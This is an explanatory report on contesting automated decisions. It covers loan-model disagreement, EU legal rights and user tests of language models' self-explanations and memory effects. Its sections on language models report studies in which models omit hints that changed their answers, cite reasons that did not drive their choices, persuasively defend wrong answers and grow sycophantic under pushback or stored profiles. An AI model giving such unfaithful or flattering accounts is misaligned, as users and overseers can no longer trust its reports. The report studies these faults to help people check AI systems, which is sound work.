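Training a model involves choices that nobody can fully justify, including some random ones. Different choices produce models that are about equally accurate overall but give different results for some individuals. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 60 reject an applicant while 40 approve her. If she deserves the loan, 60 models are wrong, and if she doesn't, 40 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell people how the models split in their case.

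This minimum cannot exceed 50%, and it doesn't show which models are wrong. It is a strong reason for a person to look at the case, but it doesn't by itself show that the applicant should have got the loan. Agreement among the models also proves little, because they may all have learned the same bad pattern. In the pneumonia project, both the rule learner and logistic regression treated asthma as protective.

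#### Errors in the file

If a person can prove that a lender used false information about her, and that the true information would have changed the decision, the lender must reverse the decision or doubt its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend letting people see the data used about them and run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs ("what-if" access).

The constructed loan case narrowly fails to meet their condition. Correcting the debt record lowers the risk only to 0.56, so the bank may still refuse the loan after correcting the file.

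#### Facts the model never considered

A student accused of cheating can produce drafts, handwritten notes or a version history. The accusation may have been reasonable given what the software measured, but not once somebody considers the drafts. Yaojun's thalassaemia is the same kind of evidence.

Freiesleben and colleagues rely on the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. They prove that a decision-maker who makes the best possible use of extra evidence will, on average, make no more mistakes than one who lacks it. A real lender has no model that takes in the new facts, so the applicant has to explain why they matter and negotiate with the lender. Extra evidence can't prevent some mistaken refusals, because nobody can show today that, for example, an applicant with poor prospects will win the lottery next year and repay the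 loan.

### How far the argument reaches

The proofs concern whether a decision was inaccurate, not whether it rested on a wrong reason. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections, including objections to the use of forbidden attributes. If changing only an applicant's ethnicity would turn a refusal into an approval, the lender used something it had no right to use, and the applicant does not have to prove that she would have repaid. One counterfactual can be enough to show this kind of wrong reason.

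Whether the postcode in the loan case is a wrong reason depends on the standard. If people in that postcode really do default more often, the refusal at 0.56 may be epistemically correct, and the applicant has no claim under the scheme of Freiesleben and colleagues. She may still have a good claim that a bank should not refuse her because of her neighbours.

The gap between the levels may also be narrower than the table suggests. Exactly one decision is wrong when two nearly identical people deserve the same decision and get opposite ones, and some models must be wrong when equally good models disagree about one person. The conflict alone doesn't show which is wrong in either case. The important difference is that a counterfactual program searches for the nearest case with a different outcome, and it will find one for almost anyone close to the threshold, since every threshold separates some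 people who are nearly alike. Disagreement among randomly chosen models is therefore better evidence than a small change that flips the decision. A flip in an absurd direction, as with the larger loan, deserves more attention.

That example does not show how often lenders' models behave absurdly, because Freiesleben and colleagues intentionally used an overcomplicated model. It classified 68% of the test cases correctly. Approving everyone would have been more accurate, since 70% of the applicants in the data were good risks.

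Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging only an approximation of the model. This doesn't apply to a what-if query, because the answer comes from the model that made the decision. But the applicant has to be sure that the lender used the same version of the model for the query as for the decision.

Huang and Grote ask for enough evidence to start a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask for enough to overturn a decision. A suspicious counterfactual can get a person a review. To overturn the decision, she will usually need to find an error in the file, identify a fact that the model ignored, or prove that it used a forbidden factor.

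### What a person can demand in the European Union

The GDPR lets people ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it makes a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. If the decision rests on a contract or on their consent, they can also demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what such information must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score indicating very good credit. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this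 information was false, because someone with that score should not have been refused.

The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, so that they can contest the decision. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

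A company that considers the information a trade secret has to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The applicant in the constructed loan case could therefore ask the bank:

- for a copy of the data it used about her, and for the correction of any errors
- how it used each item, including her postcode
- what the result would have been with the corrected debt record, with another postcode, and with both
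- for a human review in which she can submit further evidence.

She should ask explicitly about both changes together, because a bank that tested each change alone could truthfully reply that neither would have made a difference. The Court wrote only that such information "could" be appropriate, so the bank might explain the decision in another way. The Court also did not give people a right to run queries themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to an explanation may include what-if access and information about disagreement between models, but this is their reading of the law.

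The GDPR rules apply to decisions based solely on automated processing. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes two wider protections for borrowers. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. From 20 November 2026, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a right to an explanation and a review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision.

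Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation, not the company that built it. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

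The AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, has made it less clear when people can start using Article 86. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Article 86 is not in those sections, so on a plain reading it already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until they take effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems on the market before December 2027 will generally come under the high-risk requirements only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. Until a court or regulator settles whether Article 86 can be used without the postponed sections,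 the GDPR gives a refused applicant a firmer basis for her request.

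## Checking a language model's own account of its reasons

The easiest way for a user to get an explanation of a language model's answer is to ask the model, which can give reasons in ordinary sentences within seconds. But the model writes this explanation as it writes everything else, by producing likely text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer.

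### What an assistant shows its users

A language model can write the account of its reasons before or after its answer, and software may shorten that account before the user sees it.

| Account | How it arises | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model writes out steps, then continues from them to an answer. | It can leave out a factor that affected the answer. |
| Summary of the trace | A model condenses the trace for display. | It can drop the one sentence that mattered. |
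| Explanation after the answer | The user asks why, and the model writes reasons that fit the answer. | The reasons can fit the answer without having produced it. |

The reasoning trace, which the model writes before its answer, is the explanation most likely to have helped cause that answer, because the model generates each part of its text from what comes before. However, users of commercial assistants rarely see the trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seems to be a summary instead of the reasoning their models wrote. Some open models, such as DeepSeek R1, show the full trace, but someone who opens the "thinking" panel of a commercial assistant is probably reading a summary and has no original to compare it with.

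A model's full trace can be less useful than the shorter explanation it gives the user. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for Qwen 3, a family of open models. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, but the explanations were the better guide to what the models did in similar cases. The researchers suggest that the important factors may be harder to pick out of a long trace.

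### Tests with planted hints

Nobody can look up a model's true reasons and compare them with its account. Researchers get around this by planting a reason themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

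If the model chose C without the professor's remark and B with it, the remark very probably changed its answer. An explanation for B based only on chemistry is then unfaithful, even if the chemistry sounds convincing.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on models from early 2025. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's stated opinion and an answer placed in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Even a reader with the full trace would usually have found no sign of the hint. The traces that omitted it were longer on average than those that included it, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space.

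These rates don't carry over to current assistants. Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models resist planted hints more often, so researchers have fewer switched answers to examine. They quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from later in 2025: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." Ignoring the professor's remark is an improvement, but it doesn't show whether a model would mention the factors that still influence it.

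### Tests that use an explanation to predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues argue for judging a model's self-explanations by whether they help readers predict its answers to similar questions, as a faithful explanation should. For example, a reader who learns that a patient's age decided a diagnosis should expect the model to answer differently when the age changes.

The researchers turned records from seven public datasets into questions with two possible answers. The questions covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees who might resign, income, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. They paired each question with a similar one, which gave 7,000 pairs. Except in the moral dilemmas, the second question came from another real record, so it described a person who could exist, and it differed from the first in at most two features.

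Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the questions and explained their answers. Five language models then played the part of the reader. Each saw the first question, the answer to it and the second question, and predicted how the model would answer the second. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If a₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and a₁ the share with it, the score is

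gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

A gain of 100% means that the explanations prevented every error the readers would have made without them, and a negative gain means that they made the readers less accurate. For GPT-5.2, the readers were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.1% with them, so the explanations removed about 35% of the errors. Gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. Among the commercial models, bigger ones were not consistently better at explaining themselves.

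In one pair of questions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new, poorly paid saleswoman would soon resign. GPT-5.2 put most weight on how recently she had joined, while Sonnet stressed that her pay was low and her post junior, given her age and education. The second question described an employee with more education who had been there longer, and the models disagreed. All five readers correctly predicted each model's second answer from its own explanation, but predicted wrongly when the researchers swapped the explanations.

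#### How much the model knows about itself

As part of a larger test of whether models have special knowledge of their own reasons, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in all five model families. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families.

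This is evidence that self-explanations contain something an outsider can't supply, but the difference is small. In every family, the outsiders' explanations produced about nine-tenths of the gain. An outsider has no access to the first model's workings and can offer only reasons that would make sense of its answer. Most of the benefit may come from sensible reasons that many models share, and a user looking for an unusual, unjustified reason is likely to get less help.

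#### Invented and omitted factors

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five readers predicted wrongly after reading it. Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these readers would have been wrong without the explanation, so it did not necessarily cause every error.

Some explanations cited a factor that had not determined the choice. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. It sacrificed the men both times, which a principle of inaction can't explain. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same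 question.

Other explanations left out a factor that did matter. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, its explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, but its answer changed when both were changed. Because they were changed together, it's unclear from this comparison whether race, marital status or both affected the answer.

Although these cases could reflect concealed bias, the researchers conclude from the overall pattern that models mostly have trouble putting into words how they use factors relevant to the task. On the income questions, explanations misled more often when education or occupation had changed, but not when race, sex or age had. On the breast cancer questions, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to mislead when the change was to whether the patient had received radiation therapy.

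Some errors occurred because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, rather than because of the explanation. To measure this effect, the researchers calculated the score of an ideal reader who always knew one Qwen model's most common answer. That reader would have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with 36% with the explanations, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

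The gain varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% across all the models on the diabetes questions but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, readers did worse with explanations from six of the 18 models, all six of them open models, than with no explanation. The study used language models as readers, so it shows that the explanations contain useful information but does not show that people would extract it.

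### How an account can help and still hide the reason

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. The model bases most decisions on income and debts, but also favours people who went to a certain school. Its explanations mention only income and debts. A reader has to predict its answers to 100 altered applications:

| What changed in the application | Number of cases | Right without the explanation | Right with the explanation |
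|---|---|---|---|
| Income or debts | 90 | 63 | 81 |
| School only | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 68 | 81 |

The explanation never mentions the school, but the decision flips whenever the school changes. In those cases, a reader without the explanation guesses and is right half the time, while one who trusts it expects no change and is always wrong. Overall, though, the explanation removes 13 of 32 prediction errors, a gain of 41%, which is better than any of the 18 models achieved.

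Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. Their findings are compatible with Anthropic's because a hint test checks for one particular omission, while a prediction test averages over many ordinary changes, most of which the model may explain well. An applicant who suspects that her school influenced the decision needs the kind of evidence a hint test provides.

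### What explanations do to readers

A faithful explanation helps little if people find an unfaithful one just as convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that research on such explanations still mostly measures trust and reliance, and rarely measures whether people make better decisions.

Palod and colleagues measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave high school graduates difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most could follow but not solve. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

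| Participants saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The researchers' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. One-sided arguments did lead people to accept more wrong answers. But traces led people to accept more right answers and barely changed how often they accepted wrong ones. Summaries, like two-sided arguments, led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone. People who saw traces judged 60.4%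 of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments on both sides.

People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against. The difference from seeing the answer alone was about seven judgments in a hundred, which chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The two-sided format is still worth using, since it takes only one extra sentence in a prompt and gives the reader an objection to examine. It seemed most useful to people who thought they might solve the problem given more time. They judged 64.0% of the answers correctly with arguments on both sides, and 47.4% with the answer alone.

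More worryingly, participants rated 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI arrived at its answer. Those arguments could not be a record of how R1 reached its answers, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them afterward. Participants gave the same rating to only 56.5% of the traces, which R1 wrote while working toward its answers. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, although half of all the answers in the study were wrong.

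*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnoses with an AI's help. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

#### When explanations help people catch errors

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect of an explanation also depends on the kind of problem. In one experiment, 27 students first solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. The AI's answer raised their average accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation did not improve accuracy further (it was 48.8% afterward), but it raised the students' confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

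A second experiment divided 100 students into groups and gave them an AI that solved six of ten puzzles correctly. Students who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, while those who saw the probability it gave each option corrected 37.5%. The paper's abstract presents this as evidence that explanations suppress people's ability to recover from the AI's errors and that probabilities work significantly better. The revised discussion withdraws both claims because the differences were not statistically significant. Neither explanations nor probabilities clearly improved on the AI's answer alone.

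On logic questions from the American law school admission test, explanations helped a great deal. Again the AI was right on six questions out of ten, and 20 students in each group saw different kinds of support:

| Students saw | Questions they answered correctly | Wrong AI answers they corrected |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
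| Answer and a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

The group that read the language model's explanations did better than the AI, which scored 60%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a problem posed in words because the reader can check each step against the question, whereas someone reading a description of a visual puzzle has to translate it back into shapes. They caution that the two experiments also used different models and explanations, so the type of problem may not be the only cause. The students all had backgrounds in science or technology. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

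Explanations therefore seem most useful when the reader can check them. The law school questions contained everything needed to judge the argument. Someone who asks an assistant about a mole or a pension often can't check the reasons, and has to rely on how convincing they sound. Participants in all these experiments judged whether an answer was right, so the results don't show whether people can spot a bad reason behind a right answer.

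### How to check an account

A user can treat a model's explanation of its decision as a set of claims about how the model behaves, and test the claims that matter. Suppose a shop owner asks an assistant which applicant to interview, Tom or Anna. It recommends Tom, and its stated reason is that he has five years' experience and she has three.

The owner should ask the model for the two or three facts that decided its recommendation, in order of importance, because a short list is easier to test than an essay. She should compare the list with the facts she thinks should count, and also ask for the best argument against the recommendation.

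The owner can ask the assistant what change would alter its answer. If it replies that it would have recommended Anna had she been the one with more experience, the owner can check that prediction. A vague reply, such as that it weighed everything together, gives the owner nothing to test and deserves little weight.

**The owner should make the change in a fresh session.** In the original conversation, the model's first answer is still part of its input, and it may produce text that defends that answer. Walsh, writing for MIT Sloan, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to validate GPT-4's answers during a task. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely its replies defended those answers. GPT-4 is an old model, but the advice to check answers outside the chat is still easy to follow. The owner should also switch off the assistant's stored memory, which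 could carry her earlier preference into the new session, and avoid mentioning which applicant she favours.

The assistant's suggested tests cover only the factors it named, and the problem may be one it left out. To check whether the names mattered, the owner could swap them and leave everything else in place, including the order of the applications. If the assistant is deciding based on experience, it should now recommend Anna. If it recommends Tom again, the name probably mattered.

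**Repeating each version.** Suppose the owner runs the original five times and the swapped version five times, and the assistant recommends Tom every time. If it chose by coin toss, this would happen in about one of every thousand sets of ten runs.

She can then compare the results with the account:

| | The account named the factor | The account did not name it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it alters the answer | The account is right that this factor matters. | The account left out something that mattered. |
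| Changing it makes no difference | The account may have invented the factor, or another factor may be enough by itself. | This test gives no reason to suspect the factor. |

A result in the top left cell supports the account only on that point. The assistant could weigh experience as it claimed and still prefer men when two applicants are otherwise equal, so the owner might also try a pair with identical experience.

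**A confident, well-organised account is weak evidence that the reasons are real or the answer is right.** *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that language models asked to justify wrong answers could make those answers look correct, often by reframing the question or selecting details that favoured the answer. The owner can check for reframing by rereading her own question, and for selective detail by looking for facts about Anna that the assistant didn't mention.

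The assistant's stated confidence needs the same caution. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations helped readers more when the model's stated confidence was high than when it was low. But the high-confidence answers were right 57% of the time, compared with 68% for the low-confidence answers.

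## Finding out what changed after the system adapted

An explanation describes one version of a system. Suppose a bank refuses a loan in March and tells the applicant that it would have approved her with $2,000 more in savings. She saves the money and applies again in June, but the bank retrained its model in May, and the new version refuses her because of her debts. The March explanation was faithful when she received it. *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (Artelt, Hinder and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work that describes such explanations as expiring.

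To contest the March refusal, the applicant needs an explanation of how the version of the system that produced it reached that decision, but to plan her next application she needs an explanation of the version now in use. A bank that deletes old versions can no longer check its explanations of old decisions.

### How much an old explanation loses

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) measured how well old explanations describe an updated model. The data were card transactions from a public fraud detection dataset, sorted by time. Ozechi trained the first model on the earliest 60%, or 354,324 transactions, and divided the rest into four windows of 59,054 each.

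The model was an Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the transactions at random. An unusual transaction ends up alone after few splits, which gives it a high anomaly score. An explanation method then scored each of 376 features by how much it helped isolate the transaction.

To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced its five top-scoring features with their median values from the training data and ran the model again. If x is the original transaction and x′ the altered one, the measure of fidelity is

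|score(x′) − score(x)| / |score(x)|.

A large change means that the explanation named features the model really depended on. For each window, Ozechi altered the features named by the first model's explanation, but measured the effect on a model retrained with data up to that window. The table compares this with the effect of altering the features that the retrained model's own explanation named:

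| Later window | Change with the current explanation | Change with the old explanation | Change with five random features | Old effect as a share of current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.19% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.19% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 0.19% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.21% | 0.72 |

In this setting, the old explanation lost about a quarter of its fidelity in the first window, and the loss did not grow after that. It was still about 14 to 16 times as informative about the current model as a random choice of features. Some of the loss may come from retraining itself, since an Isolation Forest splits at random and two forests trained on identical data would also differ.

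The loss from using an old explanation may not stay fixed in other settings. Ozechi tested one dataset, one type of model and one explanation method. The mix of transactions changed over time, but statistical tests found no change in how the features related to fraud. If fraudsters had changed their methods, a retrained model might have needed quite different features, and the loss from using the old explanation could have grown with every window.

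The paper concludes that measures of detection do not reveal when a model's explanations become less faithful to its decisions. Its results are weaker evidence for this than they may seem, because detection got worse too. Between the first and last windows, the first model's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 and the fidelity of its explanations fell by 9.1%, so a company that watched only the F1 score would have noticed that something was wrong.

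### Running the same cases on both versions

The simplest way to find out what an update changed is to give the old and new versions the same cases and compare their decisions. The bank whose retrained model favoured a certain school would find the 50 people who gained a loan and the 50 who lost one, even though its approval rate had not changed. An employee can then look for what the people in each group have in common.

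Some changes of reason leave every decision as it was. To find these, the bank can run pairs of applications that differ only in the suspected factor. Suppose it refuses anyone with an estimated risk of 0.50 or more:

| School on the application | Risk, old version | Risk, new version |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured school | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Another school | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Effect of the school | 0.01 | 0.10 |

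Both versions approve both applications, but the school now changes the risk by 0.10 instead of 0.01, which is enough to decide the outcome for an applicant nearer the threshold.

An applicant can't run this comparison, because she has neither version. Someone who uses an assistant regularly can do a limited form of it by keeping a file of perhaps ten questions and their answers. Some of the questions should come in pairs that differ in a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the user's stated opinion. The user has to ask each question several times, and has to collect the answers before an update because the provider may withdraw the old version.

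### Comparing counterfactuals and rules

Two versions of a system can agree on every test case and still follow different rules. Artelt and colleagues propose revealing the difference by comparing a counterfactual from each version for the same person. An applicant whom both versions refuse might learn that the old one would have approved her if she had earned more, while the new one would also have required longer employment.

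If x is her data, and the nearest approved applications are a under the old version and b under the new one, the required changes are d = a − x and d′ = b − x. One way to compare them is by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(d, d′) = (d · d′) / (|d| |d′|).

Suppose the old version requires two more units of income, so d = (2, 0), and the new one requires one more unit of income and two more of employment, so d′ = (1, 2). The cosine between d and d′ is 2 / (2 × √5), or about 0.45. If the new version had required only three more units of income, the cosine would have been 1, because the bank would be asking for more of the same thing. Artelt and colleagues prove that, for models that give each factor a single weight and add up the results, the cosine between d and d′ equals the cosine between the two versions' weights.

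The researchers tested the method on changes they had made themselves. In one experiment, they fitted a model to house prices in areas with low nitric oxide pollution, then refitted it with the other areas included. The counterfactuals differed almost only in pollution level, as expected.

Another experiment used seven features from the German credit records. Artelt and colleagues fitted a model to applicants aged 35 or under, then refitted it with older applicants added. After the update, the model refused a few applicants whom it would have approved if they had asked for more money. Freiesleben and colleagues found the same absurdity in a model trained on these records.

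Artelt and colleagues also describe a repair in which the developer turns the behaviour that should survive the update into extra training examples, such as a refused application with a larger loan amount, labelled "refuse". Adding these examples almost eliminated the fault. The technique preserves whatever behaviour the developer chooses, so it could also carry an old wrong reason into the new version.

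#### Rules that hold before and after

Rules can be easier to compare than individual counterfactuals. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, present a tool that extracts rules from decision trees, models that reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. They simulated a retraining by splitting a set of American income records in half and fitting a small tree to each half. Both trees predicted that a certain 61-year-old man earned $50,000 a year or less. The tool then worked out which capital gains, meaning profits from selling assets, would have changed the prediction. Its rules imply the following:

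| Capital gain | Earlier version predicts | Later version predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,095.5 | Low income | Low income |
| 5,095.5 to 5,119 | High income | Low income |
| 5,119 to 5,316.5 | High income | High income |
| 5,316.5 to 7,055.5 | Low income | Low income |
| 7,055.5 to 7,073.5 | High income | Low income |
| Above 7,073.5 | High income | High income |

State and colleagues point out that an explanation from the earlier version would no longer be fully valid after the retraining. If a man had been told that a gain of 5,100 would change the result, he would find that it didn't.

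The fourth row shows what looks like a worse fault. The system predicts high income at a gain of 5,200 but low income again at 6,000. Comparing the versions does not reveal this because both versions do it, so people who check only what an update changed will miss any fault it left in place.

For models other than decision trees, the tool fits a tree that imitates the model and extracts the rules from that tree. In one of the paper's examples, the tree's predictions matched the model's in 92.1% of cases. With that much disagreement, a small shift in a threshold could come from the imitation rather than from a change in the model.

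### Describing how the data changed

A developer may want to know why retraining changed a model, and the new data can hold the answer. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, propose an indirect method:

1. Label every record "before" or "after", according to when it arrived.
2. Train a classifier to predict the label from the rest of the record.
3. Explain that classifier with any of the usual methods, such as feature attribution or counterfactuals.

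If the classifier can do no better than guess, it has found no change to explain. If it succeeds because the later applicants are younger, age will appear in the explanation. A counterfactual could show how an application from last year would have to differ for the classifier to label it as this year's.

This description explains the data, not the lender's model. For example, the applicants may have become younger even if the model ignores age. The description is still useful for suggesting what to test on the two versions of the model.

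*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes two further approaches. One represents the data by a few typical cases and tracks how these change over time. The other finds a counterfactual that applies to a group of similar people, then tracks how the group and its counterfactual change. A bank could use the second approach to report that younger applicants now need more savings while older ones need the same as before.

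There is very little evidence that lay people can use any of these comparisons. Artelt and colleagues left a user study to future work, and State and colleagues designed their interface for developers. Hinder and colleagues offer worked examples as evidence. Stefanowski sees the same lack of evidence across the field. He cites a review in which 97% of the papers said that explanations serve users, although most had not tested them on any. He adds that explaining the same model at successive dates does not show how or why it changed, and that existing measures of quality apply to one moment at a time.

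### Stored memory

When an assistant's answers change because it has stored something new about the user, she has an advantage over the bank's applicant. She can often read what the assistant has stored, she knows whether it is true, and she can switch it off.

Providers offer different controls over memory. ChatGPT has had two kinds of memory since April 2025. One is a list of saved facts that the user can read and delete one by one. The other draws on past conversations, and the list does not show everything the assistant may take from them. The user can turn off either kind, or open a temporary chat that uses neither. Claude gained memory later that year. It keeps a summary that the user can read and edit, and it also offers chats that do not use memory.

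A list of stored facts does not show which of them affected an answer. Some assistants cite a past conversation beside the answer, which is more helpful because it shows that the system looked that conversation up, but the answer might have been the same without it. Dashboards that display a model's guesses about its user also don't show whether a guess affected an answer, unless the user can change the guess and ask again.

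Memory can improve an answer, such as when an assistant remembers a user's nut allergy while suggesting a recipe. But stored information can also make an assistant more agreeable, as OpenAI observed in some cases after its GPT-4o update. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models context from two weeks of real use by 38 people. The models tended to agree with users more when given a stored user profile, though the effect varied between models. *PersistBench* (2026) tested for two faults: using stored facts in answers to unrelated questions, and letting a user's stored beliefs sway the answer. It found that both were common in its test cases. Those cases were designed to expose the faults, so the result does not show how often memory distorts answers in everyday use.

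### A repeated-run test

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to choose between two health insurance plans. Plan A has low monthly payments but covers less of the cost of treatment. The assistant recommends Plan A, which surprises her because she mentioned in her question that she was recently diagnosed with diabetes. She looks in its memory and finds a note from two years ago that she is healthy and rarely sees a doctor.

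She asks the same question 20 times with memory on and 20 times with memory off, each time in a new chat. The assistant recommends plan A in 17 of the 20 runs with memory and in 6 of the 20 without. The difference is 85% − 30%, or 55 percentage points. Chance accounts for some of this, since another 40 runs would give slightly different numbers. The standard error, which measures this variation, is

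√(0.85 × 0.15 / 20 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 20) ≈ 0.13.

An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from about 30 to 80 percentage points, or 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The size of the effect is uncertain, but chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

She would have learned little from one run with memory and one without. If the assistant recommends plan A 85% of the time with memory and 30% of the time without it, the chance of getting plan A with memory and the other plan without it is 0.85 × 0.70, or about 60%. The other 40% of the time, she would see no difference or a difference in the wrong direction. If memory had no effect and the assistant recommended plan A 57.5% of the time either way, the chance of getting plan A only in the run with memory would still be 0.575 × 0.425, or about 24%. Seeing that result once should therefore make her only a little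 more suspicious.

Several precautions make the test more reliable:

- Use exactly the same question each time, and alternate between runs with and without memory in case the provider changes something midway.
- Stop the assistant from saving new memories during the test if the product allows it. Otherwise it may store the fact that she keeps asking about plan A.
- Decide beforehand how many runs to do. Someone who stops as soon as the results look suspicious will often find an effect that isn't there.

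The result shows that something in the memory affected the recommendation, but not that the old note about her health did. The memory may also include her preference for low monthly payments, which would be a good reason to suggest plan A. She can delete the health note, leave everything else, and run the question 20 more times. If recommendations of plan A fall to about 6 in 20, the note was probably responsible. If they stay near 17, she should look at the other entries, including pairs in which either entry might be enough on its own to keep the recommendation in place.

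Finding no difference would be less informative. When both rates are near 50%, 20 runs of each kind leave the difference uncertain by about 31 points either way, so the test can easily miss a moderate effect. Few questions are worth 40 runs anyway, and it is quicker to turn memory off and put every relevant fact in the question. The woman would not learn what had gone wrong, but the old note could no longer influence her answer.

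### Correcting a system through its explanations

A user who finds a wrong reason may be able to correct it, which changes the system again. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a system built for this, which explains each prediction to the user and lets her correct the explanation. If a mail filter put a message in the wrong folder because of a certain word, for example, she could see this and tell the filter to give that word less weight. With an ordinary learning system, she could only move the message and hope that the filter learned the right reason.

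Kulesza and colleagues report that participants who used the new approach understood the system 52% better than those who used a traditional one, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary users can act on a system's reasons, but it is more than ten years old. Words in a message are also easy for anyone to judge, and few current systems have reasons that a user can adjust one at a time.

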